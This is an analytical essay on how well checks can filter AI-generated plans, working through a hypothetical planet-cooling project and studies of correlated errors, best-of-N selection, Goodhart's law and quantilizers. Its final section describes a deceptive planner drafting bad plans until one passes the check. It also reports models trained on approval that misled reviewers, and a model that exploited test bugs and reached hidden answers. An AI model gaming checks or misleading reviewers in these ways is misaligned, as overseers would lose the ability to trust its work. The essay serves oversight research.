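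The kind of bad plan that gets through also matters. JBlack, a commenter on the dialogue, argued that effective plans are more likely to be harmful, and that as problems become more complex, effective and beneficial plans become rare faster than effective and harmful ones. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 works, and that 1 in 10 of those does no serious harm. Out of a million plans, 999,000 fail, 900 work but cause serious harm, and 100 are good. A perfect check of whether plans work would remove all 999,000 failures, but a plan picked at random from the rest would have a 90% chance of causing serious harm. Without the check, the chance of picking a plan that works and causes serious harm would be only 0.09%. If failed plans do little damage, the overseer could be safer with no check than with one that only tests whether plans work.

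### Seven bits or thirty-three

It is often easier to do these calculations with odds. A check multiplies the odds that a plan is good by

(share of good plans that pass) / (share of bad plans that pass),

which is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 in the example. The *bits of selection* that a check provides are the base-2 logarithm of this factor, so one bit doubles the odds. A factor of 90 is about 6.5 bits. Independent checks multiply the odds, so their bits add up. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an overseer needs 13.3 bits to reach even odds, and two independent checks provide 13.0. When half of the first check's false passes also pass the second check, the second check provides only 0.8 bits.

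Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, questioned whether the rarity of good plans matters as much as Wentworth thinks. In an exchange that appears in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he asked why it matters whether 1% of plans are good or only 0.00000001%. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, which didn't seem to him like a qualitative difference. He would also be surprised if people could get 50 bits but then hit a fundamental obstacle to getting more.

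If the checks are independent, the arithmetic supports him. With the error rates above, when 1 in 100 plans is good, a plan that passes two checks is about 98% likely to be good. When only 1 in 10 billion is good, reaching the same probability takes six checks, so four more checks are enough to offset good plans being a hundred million times rarer.

JBlack objected that any test for harmful plans will sometimes wrongly pass one. Suppose it passes one bad plan in a million. If there are 100 bad plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans will pass for each bad plan that does, but if there are 10^50 bad plans for every good one, 10^44 bad plans will pass for each good one. Steinhardt replied that this would put a fixed limit on the number of bits a check can provide. With a false pass rate of 1 in 128, the limit would be 7 bits, because even a check that passed every good plan could only multiply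 the odds that a plan is good by 128. In practice, he said, people can get more bits by double-checking and combining several sources of information. JBlack answered that these extra checks aren't independent, and had the intuition that a more complex problem would need disproportionately more checks, and probably more types of check.

Adding checks raises the limit on how far an overseer can narrow the set of plans, but a limit remains if some bad plans can pass every available check. Suppose 1 bad plan in 100,000 can do so. Then all the checks together can multiply the odds that a plan is good by at most 100,000, or 16.6 bits. If 1 plan in 10,000 is good, this is enough to reach odds of ten to one in the plan's favour. If 1 in 10 billion is good, the odds are still 100,000 to one against it, however many checks the overseer adds. More checks can therefore close the gap between 7 and 33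 bits if they fail independently, but not if they share a blind spot even this rare.

### Whether checks fail together

Software engineers have studied a version of this problem for decades. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers hope that separate teams will make different mistakes, so that a majority is almost never wrong. In the 1980s the Airbus A310 used two separate programs for some of its wing controls, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long.

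Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not supposed to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

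Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and all were right on more than 99%. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

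The student programmers did not need to communicate to produce this result. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts were hardest for them, the answers were surprisingly similar. Something like this probably happens with plans. The first check removes the bad plans whose flaws are easy to see, so the flaws in the bad plans that reach the second check are harder to see than average.

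Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covered one small program written mostly by students, so we can't infer from it how often errors coincide elsewhere. It also doesn't show that extra versions are useless. A second check that shares half of the first one's errors still removes the other half, but it is a mistake to multiply the two error rates as if the errors were independent.

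It is hard to test whether two checks fail independently. If each passes 1 bad plan in a million, independence would mean that only 1 in a trillion passes both, but confirming this directly would take trillions of plans already known to be bad. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

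The old objection to N-version programming was that N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions again. An overseer could similarly ask a hundred AI models to review each cooling design. Whether this is much better than asking one depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

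Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure this. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An earlier measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

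k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely. Suppose the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions. Then k = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% we would expect from independent models, so the second model misses 55% of the first one's errors. This is close to the last column of the table. The researchers' measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they put on each.

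One study compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the trend.

In another experiment, nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The bias wasn't limited to models from the same family, so an overseer can't remove it just by getting the planner from one company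 and the checker from another.

These correlations come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and from models much weaker than those available in 2026. Reviewing a plan for the stratosphere is a very different task. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect models to make more varied mistakes on questions that nobody can answer yet.

The government would probably do better with checks that work in different ways. A laboratory test of whether the particles clump and a diplomat's opinion of the neighbouring countries are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But different methods can share a mistake if they start from the same instructions. All 27 programs would have failed together if the specification had been wrong, and every reviewer may overlook the monsoon if the government's list of possible harms leaves it out.

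### Ten hours per plan

Steinhardt thought that anyone who could tell good plans from bad could use an optimizer to find good plans even if they are rare. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how this would work if checking a plan meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours. In Steinhardt's example 0.00000001% of plans are good, or 1 in 10 billion, so someone would have to work for about 11 million years without a break to expect to find one. Habryka's own estimate, about 100 million plans and roughly 100,000 years, was too low.

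The numbers are more manageable at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. An overseer would need about 13,700 candidates to expect one good plan to survive three independent checks. The first check would cover all of them, the second about 140 and the third two or three. If each review took ten hours, the first round would take 137,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year, and the second only 1,400 hours. Since nearly all the reviewing time goes into the first round, it makes sense to begin with a quick automatic check and save the experts for the plans that pass. The automatic check still has to pass most of the good plans, because the experts will never see the ones it rejects.

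Steinhardt had in mind a more efficient method than reviewing every plan. People would judge some plans, and a neural network would learn to imitate their judgments. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a score as the reward) would then train the planner to produce plans that the network rates highly. He thought current versions of this technique could easily provide 33 bits, but that a real problem might need far more, and he put even odds on a figure between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. At 1,000 bits, only about 1 plan in 10^301 would be good, so nobody could find one by reviewing random samples, and the planner itself would have to improve.

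Habryka doubted that the AI could learn from so few successes. Steinhardt answered that reviewers can give useful feedback before they see a good plan. Researchers have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people say which of two attempts looked more like one, so the robot could learn long before it succeeded. Reviewers could also mark which part of a plan is bad, and a sophisticated AI could predict their verdicts on plans they haven't seen.

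This weakens the 100,000-year calculation, but it relies on reviewers being able to see which bad plans are closer to good ones. People can see this with backflips. However, a cooling design that is safe except for one effect on the monsoon may look better to reviewers than a clumsy design that is safe throughout. Habryka agreed that comparisons would help, but still didn't expect them to yield 33 bits in a reasonable time if each judgment took ten hours.

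He also argued that recognising success often isn't enough to produce it. If a Go program loses 99.999% of its games against an expert AI, knowing which games it won doesn't necessarily let people make it an even match, because the program may have some structural weakness. His other examples were a self-driving car that never has an accident, a novel as good as Harry Potter, and an AI that successfully hacks a computer system. The hacking example now supports Steinhardt, since AI agents can find and exploit real vulnerabilities. But an attack on a computer system, unlike a cooling design, has a quick and clear result.

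Even if the training works perfectly, it teaches the planner to produce plans that the reviewers approve of. Suppose again that 1 plan in 10,000 is good and that reviewers approve 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. Only 0.9% of the plans they would approve are good, so if the trained planner produces only such plans, in the same proportions as before, each has a 0.9% chance of being good. The training saves the reviewers a lot of time, but the final plan is no safer than one they found by reading millions of candidates.

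A trained system can sometimes do better than its teacher, though. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on answers supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 sets of language tasks. On average, the larger models got 75.1% of answers right before training and 82.5% after, while their teachers got 79.2%, so the larger models had not copied all of their teachers' mistakes. They tended to gain more where their own mistakes had been less like their teachers'. This gives some support to Steinhardt's approach, especially if reviewers' errors are scattered and the planner already knows enough to correct them. It is less encouraging about flaws that neither the reviewers nor the planner would recognise.

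## What choosing the highest-scoring plan does to the score

Many checks give each plan a score, such as a predicted benefit or a rating out of ten, rather than just passing or rejecting it. If we carry out the plan with the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the plan is, because the top plan is likely to be one that the check overrated. AI researchers use the same method, called *best-of-N*, to choose among the outputs of language models. They produce N candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

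### The best of a thousand designs

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. In their simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Smith and Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the curse to explain why the supermarket queue a shopper chooses can move more slowly than expected.

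The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* corrected.

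Now suppose that the true values of the cooling designs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The check adds an independent error with the same distribution:

score = true value + error.

The table shows what happens on average when the government picks the highest score.

| Designs considered | Score of the chosen design | Its true value | True value if the check made no errors |
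|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A design usually gets a very high score by being both good and lucky. True values and errors vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the winning score. Considering more designs still helps, but it also widens the gap between the score and the true value.

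If all the scores are equally reliable, the government should still pick the highest-scoring design, but the curse affects whether it should go ahead at all. Suppose the side effects of any cooling program are so harmful that only a design worth more than 2 justifies them. The highest-scoring of 100 designs, with a score of 3.5, seems more than good enough, but on average it is worth only 1.8.

### Correcting the winner's score

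Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the analyst believed about the plans beforehand. If true values have mean m and variance s² (the square of their standard deviation), and errors are independent with mean 0 and variance e², then for normal distributions

expected true value = m + (score − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

With m = 0 and s² = e² = 1, the fraction is one half, so a score of 3.5 shrinks to about 1.8. The corrected score is right on average, even for a plan picked because it scored highest.

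If the check is equally reliable for every plan, the correction lowers the high scores without changing their order. The order can change when some plans are harder to assess than others. Suppose 900 of the designs use familiar technology, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 100 use something new, with errors of standard deviation 2. True values have the same distribution in both groups. The best score among the new designs averages about 5.6, compared with 3.6 among the familiar ones. But the correction multiplies scores by 0.2 for new designs and 0.8 for familiar ones, which gives expected true values of 1.1 and 2.9. A government that went by the raw scores would usually choose a new design when a familiar one was the better choice.

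To apply the correction, an overseer has to know how good plans of this kind usually are. If the average design were worth −2 rather than 0, a score of 3.5 would shrink to 0.75. He also has to know how large the errors are, and he can't work that out from a thousand scores alone. If the scores have a variance of 2, the true values and the errors might each contribute 1, or the true values might contribute 0.2 and the errors 1.8. In the second case, with an average of 0, a score of 3.5 would shrink to 0.35.

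One way to estimate the errors is to have several reviewers score the same plan and see how much they disagree, but this misses any error they all share, such as a mistake in the climate model they all use. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later paper. This method can estimate from a group of plans how good such plans usually are, so the analyst doesn't have to guess. It works well when people have seen how earlier plans of the same kind turned out, but nobody has yet seen how any cooling design turns out.

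### One enormous mistake

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If the check's errors are sometimes enormous, considering more plans can make the result worse.

Suppose the check works as before, except that 1 plan in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is still worth 1.1 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth 1.6. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth only about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that at least one plan got the extra points, and such a plan almost always scores highest. Testing the check could easily miss the fault, since a sample of 100 random plans has a 90% chance of including none of these plans.

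*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that what happens as the winning score rises without limit depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. The error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than every exponential function e^(−cx) with c > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both very tall, because height is light-tailed. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers' fortunes add up to ten billion dollars, one of them is probably a billionaire and the other probably isn't. A plan's score is likewise the sum of its true value and the check's error. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, a huge score is probably nearly all error and is almost no evidence of the plan's true value.

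Write V for the true value and X for an independent error. Kwa and colleagues proved, under some further technical conditions, that as the threshold t grows,

- E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] if X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V;
- E[V | V + X ≥ t] grows without limit if the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper bound.

Normally distributed errors in the score have light enough tails that a plan chosen for its extraordinary score is still worth more on average than a plan picked at random. This advantage disappears if the errors are heavy-tailed.

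The assumption that errors are independent of true values also matters. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the check scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but for plans worth between −1 and 1 it makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error, because such errors are more common than extraordinary plans. Kwa and colleagues say that the plan's expected value approaches 0 as the score rises. It should approach 1, because mediocre plans worth close to 1 need smaller errors to reach a high score, but it still can't grow beyond that.

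They also looked for heavy tails in two *reward models*, neural networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But there were more than 10^2000 possible texts, so the search could easily have missed some enormous errors.

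We can only guess which kind of errors a check on cooling designs would make. Physics probably limits how wrong a forecast of the average temperature can be. Forecasts of how other countries will respond seem much more likely to be far off, since wars vary so much in size.

An overseer can remove the heavy tail by capping the score, but this can discard real information. As Kwa and colleagues point out, capping a stock-trading program's rewards removes its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Capping only the temperature benefits would be safer, since the government has little use for a design that overshoots the target.

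### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses those forms to interpret experiments on language models.

The *regressional* form is the optimizer's curse. The score contains noise, so choosing the highest-scoring plan tends to favor plans whose scores were raised by noise. If the noise is normal and independent, plans with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest.

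In the *extremal* form, a pattern that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and so gives high scores to answers that are far too long. A climate model that fits the effects of past volcanic eruptions could be wrong in the same way about a design that uses ten times as many particles as any eruption. Picking the highest score tends to select such designs, because the model is most likely to be badly wrong about unusual ones.

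In the *causal* form, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. Careful engineers may write longer chapters on monitoring, so designs with long monitoring chapters have usually been better. But asking the planner for longer chapters wouldn't make the aircraft safer.

Unlike the other three forms, the *adversarial* form requires a planner that tries to mislead the check. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

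### Best-of-N in language models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how much choosing answers by an imperfect score improves their real quality. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then picked the answers that a proxy scored highest and scored them with the gold model.

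As they picked from more answers, the gold score first rose and then fell. They described the amount of selection by its KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. For best-of-N this is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

and with d = √KL, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α term is the improvement from selection, and the β term is the damage, which grows faster. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at about 150 candidates, and the whole gain would be gone at about 24 million.

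Gao and colleagues guessed the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000. Larger proxies did less damage to the gold score. Independent normal noise can't explain a falling gold score, and Gao and colleagues thought the extremal form of Goodhart's law was mainly responsible. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depended on the true quality of the answers.

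The basic problem isn't limited to these older models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can do badly even if the reward model is very accurate on average. An answer that a language model gives an average of 3 times in N attempts has about a 95% chance of turning up at least once in those attempts. But because the answer is so rare, even a large error in its score adds little to the average error, so the reward model can overrate it badly and still look accurate. In the worst cases, the loss from picking the overrated answer grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. Considering 100 times as many answers can therefore make the loss ten times as large.

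Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They increased the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from, M, from 600 to 300,000 and picked from up to 8,192 answers to each question. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), so each extra comparison helped less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

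Their mathematical model puts a ceiling on the gain from selection:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the amount of selection, measured as a KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data-dependent part of the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Beyond that point, picking from more candidates can't help without more comparisons.

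If nobody has compared the outcomes of any plans relevant to cooling the planet, M is effectively 0 and so is the ceiling. But the model underestimates the government's scientists. It assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, while scientists know physics that applies to designs they have never seen. They have much less knowledge to rely on when they predict how other countries will react.

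Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models retry programming tasks until their code passed such tests, then tested that code much more thoroughly. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the passing code was to be wrong.

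This happens even though each attempt is independent of the last, because easy tasks get solved early. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of correct code on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. On both kinds, 1% of attempts produce wrong code that passes. About 96% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. After 20 failures, the task is almost certainly hard, and only about 9% of the programs that pass on the next attempt are correct. Similarly, if the government's check rejects 999 cooling designs and passes the last one, the long run of failures is a reason to doubt that design.

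Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed as a loss. With a loss of 4, the best policy for all four models they tested was to stop after at most five attempts, even ignoring the expense of each attempt. With a large enough loss, it was best to make no attempts. A government that would suffer far more from a bad cooling design than it would gain from a good one might be in the same position.

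### A simulator that picks a robot's next move

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests choices that depend on predicted effects, so its setup is closer to choosing among plans than picking a language model's answer is. A simulated robot arm had to do household jobs without touching obstacles or people's hands. Before each move, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, a simulator predicted their results, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions but not to the simulated world where the robot acted.

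Across all 60 tasks and three types of error, picking from 75 candidate plans instead of taking a single plan raised the share of jobs finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, those shares would have been 49.8% and 4.5%. More candidates still helped on average, but the simulator's errors prevented most of the possible reduction in violations.

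Some tasks went much worse. In one group of tasks involving human hands, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from five attempts in ten with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75. The researchers chose these examples because the effect was strong, and ten attempts is a small sample.

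Their test of a safety filter is more worrying for an overseer. The filter discarded every sequence that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, and the robot took the most promising of the rest. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the number of unsafe choices that got through from 95 to 161. With more candidates, the search found more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted would be safe and productive, so no filter that relies on those predictions could have caught them.

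### Fewer candidates and lower scores

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. In the example with normal errors, this gives a worse result on average, since the highest-scoring of 10 designs is worth 1.1 and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth 2.3. In the example with the 10-point mistakes, stopping at 100 is better than going on to 1,000. To know where to stop, the government would have to know which kind of check it has. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold scores, which an overseer lacks before execution.

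An overseer can also follow high scores less strictly. Khattar and colleagues tried a soft version of best-of-N, in which a higher score makes a candidate more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, the soft version raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement was smaller when the simulator put objects in the wrong places. The best degree of softness also depended on the type of error, which an overseer might not know.

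Pessimistic scoring lowers a plan's score more when the score is more uncertain. In the earlier example, the best new design scored 5.6 and the best familiar one 3.6. Subtracting two standard deviations of error leaves 1.6 for the new design and 2.6 for the familiar one, so the government would correctly choose the familiar one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested a pessimistic method on school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-N, but kept rising with the pessimistic method.

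Too much pessimism about uncertain scores, though, can rule out good answers just because they are slightly unusual, and every plan is unusual on a project that nobody has ever tried. Pessimism also requires some way of telling which scores are uncertain. Agreement between climate models doesn't show that a score is reliable if the models share the same flaw.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-N by changing the goal to win rate, which is how often a method's answer beats another in a direct comparison. It also proposes a variant that provably avoids exploiting errors in the score. Win rate is a sensible goal for a chatbot, which answers millions of questions. But it counts a narrow loss and a catastrophe equally, so it is a poor guide for a government that can carry out only one plan.

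### Choosing at random from plans people trust

The Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. She was worried about systems that maximise a score that leaves out something important, such as a stock-trading program scored on the money it makes but not on whether it causes a crash. Her proposed system, a *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of plans that people already trust, ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 1%.

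This limits the risk even if the score is badly wrong. Suppose 1 trusted plan in 10,000 is harmful. Picking from the top 1% makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as before, so the chance of a harmful plan is at most

(1/10,000) / (1/100) = 1/100.

The risk reaches 1 in 100 only if every harmful plan is in the top 1%. In general, picking from the top fraction q of plans multiplies the risk by at most 1/q. The table shows the tradeoff between safety and quality for different values of q. The true values are calculated using the earlier example with normal errors.

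| Share of trusted plans to pick from | Highest possible chance of harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 2.4 |

Best-of-N gives a similar guarantee if its candidates come from the same trusted distribution. The chance that at least one of 100 such plans is harmful is at most 1 in 100, so the chance that the highest-scoring plan is harmful can't exceed that. Choosing at random among the top-scoring plans becomes useful when there are more than 100 candidates. If the government took the highest-scoring of a thousand trusted designs, the chance of harm could be nearly 1 in 10. Picking at random from the top ten would lower the limit to 1 in 100, but the government would have to explain to its citizens why it hadn't simply used the design its scientists rated highest.

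The same arithmetic limits the benefits. If only 1 trusted plan in 10,000 is good, at most 1 in 100 of the plans in the top 1% can be good, so a quantilizer choosing among them would almost certainly pick a bad or useless plan. Quantilization is therefore most useful when plans much better than usual are already fairly common. *When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion and finds that in many other cases imitating the trusted behaviour is best.

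For a flight schedule, the trusted distribution could be the schedules that airlines have used. No comparable set of plans exists for cooling the planet. The government could ask human engineers for designs, or train a model to imitate them, but people trust engineers because their bridges and aircraft have worked, and that is little evidence about how their designs would work in the stratosphere. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these plans is harmful, someone would have to carry out about 30,000 of the plans with no harmful results.

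The government could instead divide the project into familiar parts and choose each one from a trusted distribution. But if there are 100 parts, each with up to a 1 in 100 chance of harm, the upper limit on the total chance of harm is 100%, which provides no assurance of safety. Parts that are safe separately could also cause harm when combined.

It could also use the planner's own proposals as the distribution, since there are plenty of them. Choosing among them at random would give some protection against rare bad plans, but none against a flaw that most of the proposals share.

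## Plans designed to pass the check

Most of a planner's proposals may share a flaw by accident, or because plans with that flaw do well on the check. How far an overseer can rely on the check depends on which, so it helps to distinguish three planners.

An *honest planner* tries to produce good plans and says what it believes about them, but makes mistakes. An *approval-trained planner* has learned from the overseer's past verdicts what looks good to him and some of what is good. A *deceptive planner* wants an outcome the overseer would reject, and looks for plans that lead to it but that he will approve.

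### How often a bad plan gets through

The earlier check passes 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones. If people measured those rates on honest mistakes, the rates should roughly hold for an honest planner, because it doesn't design its mistakes to escape reviewers' notice.

Training a planner on reviewers' approval changes the mix of bad plans, because it discourages the flaws reviewers catch. Suppose they always miss one kind of flaw, found in 1 bad plan in 100, and always catch the rest. If training makes the flaws they catch ten times rarer and leaves the other kind alone, the share of bad plans that pass rises from 1% to about 9%. The planner has still improved, since it produces far fewer bad plans and no more of them pass than before. But if training also teaches it that the overlooked flaw goes with high scores, the number of bad plans that pass rises too.

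A deceptive planner can draft bad plans in private and submit only those it expects to pass. With a copy of the check, it would need about a hundred drafts to find one that passes, and every bad plan it submitted would pass. An imperfect forecast of the check also helps. If the planner recognises 90% of the bad plans that would pass and wrongly picks 1% of those that would fail, about 48% of the bad plans it submits get through. When half of all submitted plans are good, a plan that passes then has a 65% chance of being good, compared with 99% if the planner is honest.

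Error rates measured on ordinary plans don't apply to plans designed to pass the check. If a team tested its check on a thousand known bad plans and caught 990, a deceptive planner would submit plans like the ten that passed. Reducing the miss rate tenfold would mostly mean that the planner needed about a thousand drafts instead of a hundred to find one that passes. That protects the overseer only if the planner can't easily produce that many drafts, or if no bad plan that suits its aims can pass.

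### Models that learned to convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of approval training on two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. During training, a reward model scored the answers. The programs were scored on the two simplest tests in a larger set, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

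| Task | Training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model from chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct than before, so the reviewers were accepting more bad work. In the first row, even if they had accepted every right answer, the value of their approval would have fallen from 1.3 bits to 0.6. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote wrong programs that could pass every test a reviewer thought of.

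When the researchers trained the model using a score based on whether its answers were actually correct, it got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed score rather than from training itself.

The reviewers had only minutes, whereas a government could spend months checking a cooling design. But the models were very small by 2026 standards, and the questions had known answers. A result on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, may matter more for choosing checks. An earlier probe had spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained the model to write them. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. An overseer who tests a check by planting flaws may therefore learn little about whether it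 catches flaws that arose in training.

### Cheating on tests with exact rules

Much stronger models also find ways around a check. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, for example to get at hidden tests or answers.

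When METR counted these attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed was counted as an honest success.

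People still had to decide which passing results to believe, even though these tasks had automatic scoring and a known right answer, both of which a cooling design lacks.

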